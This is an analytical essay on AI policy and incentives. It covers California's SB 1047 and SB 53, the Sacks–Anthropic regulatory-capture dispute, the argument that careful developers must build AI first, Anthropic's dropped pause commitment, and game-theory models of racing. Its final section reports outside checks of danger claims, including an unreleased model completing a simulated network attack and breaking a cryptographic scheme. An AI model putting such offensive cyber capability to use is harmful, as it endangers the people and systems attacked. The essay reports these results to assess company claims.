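Newsom vetoed the bill in September. He agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, but he objected to covering only the largest and most expensive models. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, warned of a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. But that limit also spared small companies, so legislators who want to avoid capture may have to leave some risks uncovered.

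### Whom a rule burdens

A critic who suspects capture can start by working out who would pay for a rule. Suppose a safety law costs every firm it covers $5 million a year. The table shows that cost as a share of revenue, first if the law covers every firm and then if it covers only firms with revenue above $500 million.

| Annual revenue | Law covers every firm | Law covers firms above $500 million |
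|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 10% | 0% |
| $600 million | 0.83% | 0.83% |
| $5 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| $50 billion | 0.01% | 0.01% |

If the law covers everyone, the smallest firm pays a hundred times as large a share of its revenue as the $5 billion firm, so big companies might welcome the law even though they have to pay too. With the threshold, the small firm pays nothing and gains a slight advantage over the others. But among the firms above the threshold, the smallest still pay the largest share of their revenue, so a company that has just grown past $500 million is at a disadvantage to a giant. A threshold therefore protects startups better than it protects the mid-sized companies most likely to challenge the leaders.

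The burden of a regulation depends on more than a company's revenue, because a company that already does what the law requires has little to change. Anthropic noted in its 2024 letter that SB 1047 would mandate safety plans like those that it, Google and OpenAI had already adopted, and that some other companies had none. The mandate would be a greater burden on companies without plans, even if they were just as large. This could give Anthropic an advantage over a careless rival, but it would also remove the advantage the rival had gained by being careless. A critic therefore has to decide whether competition is fair with the mandate or without it.

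A rule that favours large firms can still be justified. In *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'* (2026), Jeremy Kahn of *Fortune* compares AI rules with food safety rules. He concedes that restaurant chains probably find it easier to comply than family restaurants do, but he points out that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants and argues that the public is better off with the rules.

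### What SB 53 requires

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, and Wiener wrote a narrower bill that drew on their report. Newsom signed it in September 2025. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) sets two thresholds. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later adjustments to the model. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, including the revenue of companies that control it or that it controls.

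Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must:

- publish basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses and any restrictions on them;
- report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury;
- refrain from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless a statement was reasonable and made in good faith;
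- allow staff who work on such risks to report dangers without retaliation.

Large frontier developers must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, review it every year and justify any important change. They must summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and regularly send the state a confidential summary of the risks from models they use internally. They must give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon.

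SB 53's civil penalty for breaking the publication and reporting rules applies only to large frontier developers. A smaller developer that crosses the computing threshold has duties under these rules but does not face the penalty, and a company that only builds products on other people's models has no duties. The legislature said it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". On paper, the law therefore burdens large developers more than small ones, which is the opposite of what the exclusion theory predicts.

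The law costs the largest companies very little, though. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of revenue for a company just above the threshold. Kahn reports that by August 2026 Anthropic was earning at a rate of $65 billion a year, and for a company of that size the penalty is about 0.0015 per cent of revenue. The law also lets each developer decide what its plan contains, although the developer must then follow it.

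In its analysis of the bill, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the concessions that weakened it and says legislators made them to address opponents' concerns. Legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and kept assessments of internal models out of public view. They also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. The higher threshold helped mid-sized firms, and the lower penalty and dropped audit requirement helped the largest. At the time of the analysis, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, and three other business groups opposed it unless legislators amended it further. Anthropic, unions and safety groups supported it.

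There is therefore more evidence for the charge that the rules are weak than for the charge that they exclude competitors. Some of the best evidence concerns lobbying by groups that wanted no bill or a milder one. A critic who blames Anthropic for the concessions would have to show that Anthropic asked for them.

### Sacks, Clark and Amodei

Two weeks after Newsom signed the law, David Sacks, a venture capitalist then serving as the White House's "AI czar", wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) also quotes his charge that the company was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" hurting startups. Sacks was responding to an essay in which Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, called AI "a real and mysterious creature" and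 urged companies to be open about what they were building and to listen to people's fears.

In The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, Clark called the attack "perplexing". He said Anthropic would have preferred a national standard and had backed SB 53 only because the federal government had made no progress on one. He thought simple rules with thresholds to protect startups could help the whole industry, and compared them to food and medicine labels. He also wanted to avoid the "reactive, restrictive regulatory approach" that he believed had damaged nuclear power. His nuclear remark shows a commercial reason to want moderate rules early, since a frightened public might demand much harsher ones later.

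Amodei replied in a statement a week after Sacks's post. He wrote that Anthropic had not supported SB 53 until the bill exempted all but the largest developers, as 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* reports. The statute does include this exemption. Anthropic was also the only major developer to back the bill publicly, while OpenAI said after it passed that it could "live with it". This weakens the charge that SB 53 was a way for the leading companies to keep startups out, since most of them showed little interest in the bill.

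Sacks has a stronger case if the charge is about state laws in general. He argued that a "patchwork" of them would hold back American companies, and following many different sets of rules is harder for a small firm than a large one. Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, reports that Anthropic repeatedly opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. This helped leave states free to pass laws without California's exemptions, so Anthropic's opposition to the ban does worse on the burden test than its support for SB 53. That still does not show that Anthropic opposed the ban to burden startups, because the ban would also have blocked the laws that Anthropic wanted.

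The dispute resumed in August 2026, after the investor Gavin Baker appeared on the podcast that Sacks co-hosts. Baker said people he trusted had heard Amodei say that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic called this "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks, by then a former White House adviser, repeated his claim that Anthropic was using fear to obtain rules that only it could easily follow, and that these rules would eliminate startups and open models.

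Amodei answered that Anthropic tries to make proposals that "disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies while *advantaging* smaller competitors". He said that many of the rules Anthropic had favoured exempted companies with revenue or training spending below a set level, or applied only to the most advanced models. He agreed that AI tends to concentrate economic power because powerful models need so much computation, but said this was very different from expecting only one or a few companies to exist. Sacks replied that a regulator would be a "DMV for AI" (the DMV issues driving licences in the US), and that models would wait for approval while China moved ahead.

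The objection about queues is serious, and it applies to any system that makes developers wait for permission. A three-month delay might cost a rich company some sales but bankrupt a startup that was running out of money. SB 53 has no such queue, because developers can publish their reports on the day they release a model. Anthropic's newer ideas come closer to what Sacks fears. Lansing, citing Politico, writes that the company has been quietly promoting a federal bill that would let the government block a model's release if the model posed an imminent risk of killing more than 50 people. Whether this would hurt small developers depends on details such as who must submit models for testing, how long the tests take and whether open models face extra conditions.

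A bill that burdens only a few companies also gives them a strong reason to help write it. At the 2023 hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal warned that companies would "run circles around" an agency that lacked enough money and scientific expertise. Anthropic knows far more about testing its models than a legislator does, and it can influence definitions that outsiders barely understand. The burden test can miss this influence, because a rule that applies only to the largest firms may still require only what suits them.

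### Money in the 2026 elections

Both sides funded political groups that supported their positions. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the first backers of Leading the Future, a group of political funds that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. It supports candidates who favour light national rules and opposes those it considers hostile to the industry. In February 2026 Anthropic announced it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. Brockman gave his own money, so his contribution is weaker evidence of OpenAI's position than one from the company would be.

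Such spending shows that the donors care about the outcome and gives their beliefs a wider audience, but it does not show which side is right. Spending a smaller sum does not make Anthropic disinterested, either. A company may spend $20 million because it fears a catastrophe, because it expects to do well under the rules it favours, or both.

In the prospectus it filed in October 2026, before selling shares to the public, Anthropic described its own interest in regulation. In passages that Lansing quotes, it told investors that it had advocated rules that "could increase our compliance burdens" and slow its growth "relative to competitors". It added that regulators might use its disclosures to impose stricter requirements on it than on less transparent companies. These statements are better evidence than a blog post, but companies list almost every conceivable risk in this part of a prospectus,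 partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and "could" commits Anthropic to very little. Its estimates of what each proposal would cost the company and its rivals would be much better evidence.

### When the accuser has interests too

Sacks is an investor and a former official, and investors in AI companies may lose money if regulation slows them down. 404 Media agreed that warnings like Clark's can be self-serving, but thought the argument would be more convincing from someone other than Sacks. In its view, Sacks and Elon Musk had found a better way to shape regulation by working for the president. Musk owns a rival AI company and had endorsed one of Sacks's attacks. Anthropic's defenders have interests too. Reid Hoffman, who called the company "one of the good guys", is a partner in a firm that has invested in it.

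Opposition to regulation can therefore be ideological in the critical sense too. The belief that AI rules always protect the largest companies can lead people to overlook rules written to do the opposite. If that belief keeps such rules from passing, it benefits developers and investors who oppose them, while the public bears more of the risk. A critic who makes this charge has to defend it, as Sacks has to defend his, because some opponents of regulation would hold the belief even without investments, and libertarians would deny that leaving these companies largely unregulated is unjust.

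The sociologist Karl Mannheim described the underlying difficulty in *Ideology and Utopia* (1929). Marxists had explained their opponents' ideas by their opponents' social position. Mannheim argued that if social position shapes everyone's thinking, it shapes the critic's too, and a consistent critic has to admit this. The admission seems to defeat the critique, because if tracing a view to an interest discredits it, the critic's own view is also discredited.

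Mannheim thought that people see society from particular positions, and that someone who compares what is visible from several of them can reach a fuller understanding. He therefore did not conclude that all views are equally good. He hoped that intellectuals would be good at making these comparisons, because they come from different classes and share an education that exposes them to opposing views. This is the weakest part of his answer, because intellectuals also have employers and careers. An expert on AI, for example, may depend on a developer for a salary or for access to its models.

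A better reply for a critic is to treat a person's interests only as a reason to check what that person says. Sacks's investments are a good reason to check whether Anthropic's favoured rules fall on startups. Anyone can check this for SB 53 by reading the statute, where a rival investor and an Anthropic employee will find the same $500 million threshold. Sacks's claim that China will not accept similar constraints also needs checking. Kahn points out that China already has stricter rules than the United States on labelling AI-generated content, but those rules do not create a queue for testing, so his point answers only part of the objection.

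The same reply means that a critic of Sacks must say what evidence would prove him right. A draft in which Anthropic asked legislators to lower a threshold, or to make small developers wait for approval, would support his charge. So would internal messages in which its staff welcomed a rule because it would hurt a particular rival.

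## The argument that careful companies must build AI first

David Sacks's warning about China resembles the argument AI developers use to justify building something they call dangerous. They argue that somebody will build it anyway, so it should be somebody careful.

Sam Altman made this argument to Elon Musk in May 2015, before they and others founded OpenAI. According to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, he wrote that humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". In November he told Musk, in an email that OpenAI later published, that the new organisation's bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity.

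Altman wrote this privately, years before he had a product to defend, which counts against the suspicion that OpenAI made up the argument later as an excuse. But he was also proposing a project to a possible backer, so the argument was useful to him from the start.

Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded, makes the same case for itself. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude's Constitution*, a document describing the character Anthropic wants its models to have, call the company's strategy "a calculated bet". If powerful AI is "coming regardless", they write, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

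- powerful AI is coming regardless;
- it is dangerous;
- careful developers at the frontier make the outcome safer;
- so a careful company that builds it serves everyone.

Winner took the computer enthusiasts' argument apart one assumption at a time, and the same method works here.

### "Coming regardless"

Powerful AI might be coming regardless of what Anthropic does, or regardless of what anyone does, including governments acting together. There is good evidence for the claim about Anthropic. Several well-funded companies are competing with Anthropic and would carry on if it closed. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) said that the computation used for the largest models had been growing tenfold a year, but that training still cost far less than the Hubble Space Telescope. Many companies and states can afford a project of that size.

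Altman's email made the larger claim, about humanity, and there is much less evidence for it. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it might prefer a transition lasting centuries. Askell and colleagues go further and admit that "a wiser and more coordinated civilization" would probably develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure. If so, the pace depends on how people organise themselves, which they could change.

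Critics say that people who describe AI as "coming regardless" present a choice as a fact of nature, as supporters of the American path for the internet did. This criticism is fair if the claim is that humanity cannot stop AI, but not if the claim is only that a single company cannot. A listener who accepts that Anthropic cannot stop AI by itself may easily conclude that humanity cannot stop it either.

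The people who made the forecast also helped it come true. In 2019 several of Anthropic's future founders worked out scaling laws, which describe how models improve predictably as they grow and train on more data. Partly because of these results, the same team led the training of GPT-3, which Anthropic calls arguably the first modern large language model. Altman responded to Google's lead by starting another competitor. Somebody else would probably have found the scaling laws soon, as a defender can reply, but even a few years' delay matters if the worry is that safety research won't be ready in time.

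### How much danger the argument needs

Anthropic gave two main reasons for thinking AI is dangerous. First, people may be unable to check a system much more capable than they are, just as a chess novice cannot spot a grandmaster's bad moves. Second, rapid progress could disrupt economies and the balance of power between countries, and competition could push companies or governments into using systems they have no good reason to trust.

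These dangers are a reason to build AI only if they are neither too small nor too large. In what Anthropic called optimistic scenarios, existing methods are almost enough to make AI safe, so it matters less who builds it. In pessimistic scenarios, nobody can make very advanced AI safe, so nobody should build it. Anthropic said its job would then be to collect the evidence and warn others. The case for a careful developer is strongest in the scenarios between these, where making AI safe is hard but possible with enough work.

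Anthropic acknowledged that the worst scenarios might look like the best ones until very powerful systems exist. It said it should therefore act as though it might be in a pessimistic scenario until it had enough evidence that it was not. This standard is demanding, and the company applying it would have to give up its main business if it concluded that the scenario was pessimistic.

### What careful developers add

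Anthropic's best defence of the third premise is that much safety research needs frontier models. Some dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability, and some safety methods work only on large models. If large models are very dangerous, researchers will also need them to prove it to others. A company at the frontier can also set an example. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar safety policies, and says these policies served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

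Yet a careful company also adds a competitor to the race. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic began to offer Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, from April 2026, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic's products were by then clearly at the frontier. He quotes Ruben Bloom, who recalled Anthropic employees telling him in 2022 that the company's commitment not to push the frontier was a reason to worry less. Mowshowitz concedes that the company may never have strictly promised this.

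Anthropic makes the outcome safer only if its research and example remove more danger than it adds by competing. Nobody has measured either amount. Anthropic may also not have needed a frontier model to do some of the good it did. For example, the idea of tying safeguards to a model's abilities came partly from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, though other developers had more reason to adopt the idea once one developer had done so.

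Another weakness of the argument that building AI serves everyone is that any company that considers its rivals less careful can use it, as Altman did against Google and Anthropic does against unnamed "developers less focused on safety". If every company thinks it is the careful one, the argument gives all of them a reason to race. Askell and colleagues write that commercial success is central to Anthropic's mission because it pays for research and brings influence over policy and industry norms. A company that believes this can count almost any profitable step as a public service, unless it has agreed beforehand on conditions under which it would stop.

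### The promise to pause

Anthropic set such conditions in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. If a model became capable enough to help people make biological weapons, for example, the company would need stricter protections against misuse and theft. If it could not put them in place in time, it would pause training or delay release. Mowshowitz quotes Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, telling a sceptic that the conditions for pausing were "very clear" and that the sceptic must not have read the policy.

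Williams and Freund trace an escape clause through the versions. At first it covered an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024 Anthropic could also lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk, including its own contribution, and press the US government to act.

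On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause. Version 3.0 of the policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic kept its existing protections. It also promised to publish a risk report every three to six months and a list of safety goals, which it described as public targets and not "hard commitments". Anthropic had revised the policy three more times by the end of May.

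Version 3.0 still promised delay in two situations, both involving models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams in sensitive fields:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would then delay as needed until it had a strong argument that it had contained catastrophic risk, or until it lost its lead.
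- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that argument. It would then delay as needed to match their safety.

### Why Anthropic changed it, and how people responded

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to "a collective action problem", in which each party acts sensibly but all end up worse off. If one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers "with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not happened yet.

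In its announcement of the change, Anthropic (2026) also described practical difficulties. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high. More powerful models were available before longer laboratory studies finished. The US government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Some later safeguards might also be impossible for one company, since the research organisation RAND calls its highest standard for protecting models from theft "currently not possible".

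Holden Karnofsky led the rewrite and defended it in a personal capacity. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that the old policy had put staff under enormous pressure to find that a model had not crossed a threshold, because crossing one could force a damaging pause. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements, but his account gives critics an insider's description of how a company's interests can distort its assessment of danger. His main remedy was to reduce the penalty for an honest answer. A critic would prefer to give outsiders the final judgement, which the new policy does only in part, by requiring outside review of some reports.

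Karnofsky also doubted that one company's pause would alarm others into acting. He expected a long period in which a company could neither show that its models were safe nor convince others that they were dangerous. A company that paused then might seem to be raising a false alarm. He allowed that a unilateral pause could someday be the best option, but he did not want Anthropic to commit to one in advance.

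Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them "to a mast". Mowshowitz quotes him as agreeing that the old policy was unworkable, but Habryka still wanted people to hold the company to account for breaking a promise that had given its staff "social license" to work there. If he is right, the promise mattered most to people deciding whether to join or support an AI company. Mowshowitz gave Anthropic credit for announcing the change before it had to break the commitment, but he feared that endorsing the logic of the race would make others less willing to make sacrifices for safety. Critics cited the dropped commitment again in a November 2026 statement calling Anthropic unsafe.

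Others thought the company was right. The researcher known as davidad argued that voluntary slowdowns had made sense in 2024, when they might have led to an agreement among many developers, but no longer made sense. Sam Bowman of Anthropic agreed and said the company had misjudged how the political environment would develop. Williams and Freund, who had already thought a pause unlikely, were mostly negative at first but came to prefer an honest withdrawal to a promise that Anthropic would not keep.

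The change weakens the third premise. Anthropic joined the race to be more careful than its competitors, then concluded that it could not promise to be much more careful without risking its place. It can reply that it lowered none of its existing protections and still publishes more than other developers. But supporters now have to rely more on its judgement when a danger appears, which may be when competition is strongest.

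### Racing without a false belief

A critic might explain the change by ideology, arguing that people at Anthropic have come to see the race as inevitable and that this belief survives because it suits the company. A rival explanation requires no mistaken belief. *Ideology, Irrationality and Collectively Self-defeating Behavior* (Heath, 2000) argues that rational people can keep up an arrangement that harms them, even after somebody has pointed out the harm.

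The philosopher Michael Rosen had made a similar case about oppressed majorities in 1996. As Barrett explains it in *Ideology Critique and Game Theory*, a regime can survive without deceiving anybody. Each person may want a revolt and still prefer to stay at home, because joining is dangerous and one more rebel makes little difference.

Two AI companies, A and B, can get stuck in the same way. Suppose each must choose whether to pause or race without knowing the other's choice. The numbers below show how good each company considers each outcome, counting both safety and profit, with A's number first.

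| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B pauses, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by pausing. Racing is therefore better for A by one point whatever A believes B will do, and the same holds for B. So both race and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A critic who convinced A that the race was not inevitable would not change A's decision, because A would race even if it were certain that B would pause.

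Now suppose each company would rather pause with the others than win alone, perhaps because it fears what it would have to build to win.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

A's best choice now depends on the probability, p, that B will pause. On average A can expect:

- from pausing, 4p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 3p;
- from racing, 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p.

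Pausing is better for A when 1 + 3p is greater than 2 + p, so the probability p that B pauses must be more than one half. If A thinks B is 60 per cent likely to pause, pausing is worth 2.8 and racing 2.6. At 40 per cent, pausing is worth 2.2 and racing 2.4. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each company will pause if it has enough assurance that the other will too.

In the assurance game, believing that a race is inevitable helps cause it. If each company expects the other to race, both race and so confirm their predictions, even though the race was avoidable. The belief does not benefit the companies in any simple way, since each gets a payoff of 2 when it could have had 4. A critic who says that the belief survives because it benefits the companies has to explain who gains from a race that both would rather avoid.

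The number of competitors also affects whether a company pauses. Suppose A will pause if it is more than 50 per cent likely that all its rivals will, and will race otherwise. If each rival independently has an 80 per cent chance of pausing, the chance that all of them pause is about 51 per cent with three rivals, so A pauses, but about 41 per cent with four, so A races. A new entrant can therefore lead the others to race even if it is quite likely to pause itself, and the argument for careful developers leaves out this effect.

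Karnofsky denies that today's competition fits the prisoner's dilemma, because some companies close behind the leaders would see a pause as "an opportunity rather than a warning". A rival in a prisoner's dilemma would also take advantage of a lone pause, so he may mean that these companies would rather race than have everyone stop. Two companies in a prisoner's dilemma would both gain from an enforceable agreement to pause, but a company that preferred the race would refuse to sign, and somebody would have to compel it. Karnofsky also writes that he does not see the race as a coordination problem, which is hard to reconcile with the official policy's emphasis on collective action.

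### Sankaran's dilemma and Barrett's defence

In 2020, the philosopher Kirun Sankaran turned the collective action objection into a dilemma for ideology critics. A bad convention can last because nobody gains by abandoning it alone. Even if everyone in a community came to see its rules about women's chastity as unjust, each family might still fear being the first to break them. If critics explain the convention only by distorted beliefs, they leave out this fear, so their account is inadequate. If they include it, they are doing what social scientists who study conventions already do, so the concept of ideology adds nothing.

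Barrett replies that beliefs partly determine which game people are playing. He describes three ways removing a false belief can change the game, and each could apply to AI.

A critic can change people's preferences by correcting a mistake about the consequences. A company might prefer winning alone to a joint pause because it thinks it could control whatever it built. If it learned that it could not, it might prefer the pause, and if both companies did so, the first table would become the second.

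A critic can also reveal an option people had overlooked. Barrett imagines two politicians deadlocked over a welfare bill and a crime bill because both wrongly believe that poverty and crime are part of the residents' nature or culture. Once they give up that belief, they can agree on a bill to expand opportunities. Companies that see only a choice between racing and pausing alone may have overlooked an agreement that outsiders could verify, or a law that would bind them all.

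Finally, two companies that would both prefer a joint pause may race because each wrongly thinks the other would exploit the pause. Correcting this mistake helps only if each company also knows that the other no longer believes it.

*The Explanatory Power of Ideology* adds that an ideology can prevent resistance by convincing people that their situation is natural or inevitable. An opposing ideology can give them a moral motive to resist that does not depend on weighing costs and benefits. An engineer who refuses on principle to work on a dangerous system, for example, does not first ask whether rival engineers will refuse.

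Barrett's reply answers the charge that ideology critique is redundant, because a table of payoffs does not explain why the players have those preferences or see only those options. The reply does not show that criticism alone can end a practice. In his examples of footbinding and female genital mutilation, reformers corrected false beliefs about the practices, but families also pledged jointly to give them up. The change in belief gave families a reason to pledge, and the pledges addressed the danger of being the first to stop, as Sankaran would expect.

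Companies that are really in a prisoner's dilemma need something stronger than a pledge. If a law cost each racing company two points, the first table's lone racer would get 2 instead of 4, and two racers would get 0 each. Pausing would then be better whatever the other company did. A company that feels trapped in a race therefore has good reason to ask for a law that binds everyone. Williams and Freund made this point in early 2026 and judged that Anthropic was doing less than its own argument called for. Anthropic's proposal that June to let the government block dangerous releases partly answered the criticism. Amodei wrote around the same time that earlier requests, such as transparency laws, "have felt like all that was possible". As Barrett's point about overlooked options implies, what a company asks for depends on what its leaders think they can get.

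### Which table fits AI

*Ideology vs. Collective Action* argues that philosophers have not found a conclusive argument for either explanation, and that researchers should settle the question case by case with evidence. The race among AI companies fits both tables, since companies in an assurance game also race when they expect others to. To tell which table applies, researchers would need to see how a company behaves when it is confident that its rivals will pause.

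Anthropic's promise to delay if its competitors have strong safety measures is a small piece of evidence for the second table. A company with the first table's preferences would want to break that promise as soon as the others held back. But Anthropic would judge for itself whether the conditions were met, and they may never be. The evidence would be stronger if other companies made matching promises and let outsiders check that they kept them. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT while Anthropic was holding Claude back is little evidence either way, because holding back one model is not an offer to pause if others do.

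A company's attitude to binding rules could show whether either table describes it. In both tables, a company does better when everyone pauses than when everyone races, so it should welcome a rule that makes everyone pause. Fighting such a rule would suggest that the company preferred the race. Its executives would then be misleading people when they said that AI was coming regardless, since they would be working to make sure that it came. But the company might oppose the rule for another reason, such as doubt that it would bind Chinese developers, so a critic would have to check whether the company had supported any rule that did.

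Heath suggests looking at what happens after people accept the criticism. If nearly everyone agrees that an arrangement is bad and "nothing ever changes", the cause is probably a collective action problem. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no single company could slow down without regulation. Both executives seem to understand the race quite well, which favours Heath's explanation. Barrett warns that such evidence isn't conclusive, because attitudes can shift unnoticed for a long time before behaviour changes suddenly. An executive in an assurance game who was too pessimistic about rivals would also say much the same.

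Private records would be more informative than public statements. Forecasts of what a company stood to gain if its rivals paused and it did not would show which payoffs its executives had in mind. Messages about rivals would show how likely the executives thought a joint pause was, and whether they had proposed one. Altman's 2015 emails have become public, but he wrote them before OpenAI had competitors to negotiate with.

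## Claims that a model is dangerous, and what outside checks found

Calling an AI model dangerous implies that it is powerful, so critics suspect that companies' warnings also serve as advertising to customers and investors.

In 2021 the historian of technology Lee Vinsel used the term "criti-hype" for a related habit, criticism that repeats the seller's exaggerations. The critic accepts that a product will transform the world and then deplores the transformation. The blog post *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* connects the term with an example from the writer Cory Doctorow. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, tells investors that his company is developing technology amazingly good at making people buy things, which Doctorow mocks as a "mind-control ray". A critic who warns that Meta can control minds has accepted the sales pitch, and makes it more believable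 because critics have no obvious reason to flatter Meta. When Vinsel returned to the subject in 2024, he complained that critics who decry harm often study technologies that few people use yet, according to a summary in Critical Studies of Education & Technology's *Start Where the Pain Is*.

Vinsel was writing about outsiders, but AI companies often issue the warnings themselves. That gives more reason for suspicion, but it does not show that a warning is exaggerated, and repeating an accurate warning is not hype. Anyone who calls a warning "criti-hype" is therefore assuming that the product is less capable than described. Outsiders have been able to check such claims about GPT-2, Claude Mythos Preview and Anthropic's work on cryptography.

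### GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview

In February 2019 OpenAI, then a nonprofit, announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any passage of text in a plausible style. OpenAI published a small version and withheld the largest, saying people might use it to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released bigger versions in May and August and the largest in November.

The announcement brought OpenAI far more publicity than a paper on text generation normally gets. A month later OpenAI set up a for-profit arm, and in July Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion. The order of events does not show that the warning attracted the money. OpenAI also lost some goodwill among researchers, who complained that they could not assess the model's danger without access to it.

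Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text, and the full model scored 6.91 out of 10. The version that OpenAI had released in August scored 6.72, so on this measure withholding the full model until November made little difference. By November, two graduate students at Brown University had also built and released their own copy, using about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI reported that month that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It had judged GPT-2's abilities correctly but overestimated how much people would soon misuse them. Machine-written spam became common later, with better models.

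Anthropic made a bigger claim in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview without releasing it to the public. The company said the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It gave access to large technology companies and other organisations that maintain important software, so they could fix the flaws before attackers had similar tools.

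Anthropic gave up sales by restricting Mythos Preview, but gained attention and closer ties with some very large customers. A restricted release can also have an ordinary commercial reason, such as the model being too expensive to run for everyone. Outsiders could not rule this out from the announcement, but they could test the model. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete its simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute cautioned that the simulated network had no active defenders, so the test could not show whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

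In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that researchers using Mythos Preview had significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures. The newsletter *AI Cryptanalysis / Post-Quantum Standards* reported that HAWK was withdrawn 17 hours after the public announcement, and that the method had been open to public testing since 2022 and had passed two rounds of expert review. HAWK's designers had received the result in June and had every reason to look for mistakes in it. They would not have abandoned years of work to help Anthropic's publicity, so the withdrawal is good evidence that the model could contribute to original research. It does not settle whether Anthropic needed to restrict access in April, because nobody was relying on HAWK yet and Anthropic acknowledged that its findings did not affect any system in use.

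### The lattice results

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published more surprising results about the cryptographic methods that governments want people to adopt before anyone builds a quantum computer large enough to break much of today's encryption. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has approved several of these "post-quantum" methods. Two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. ML-KEM already helps protect about 70 per cent of the browser traffic that reaches the network of the internet company Cloudflare, according to *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin 2026), published in The Record.

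An internal Claude model found the results, which Anthropic set out in four papers. One describes a new quantum attack on the mathematics behind the two standards, and the other three support the security of some kinds of lattice cryptography. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that Anthropic concluded the attack could not become a real-world threat. Anthropic was somewhat less confident in the standards over the long run, but still ranked them among the strongest methods available.

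Anthropic stood to gain a reputation for having a model that could surprise specialists. It had also just sold shares to the public. A photograph printed with Ben-Sasson's *Newsweek* essay, *Will AI really defeat cryptography?* (2026), shows the company's executives marking the offering at the Nasdaq stock exchange on 19 November. The papers came out 11 days later, too late to raise the offering price, though Anthropic still had an interest in its share price. But a false alarm could have delayed a change of encryption that governments had been planning for years, and people would have blamed Anthropic.

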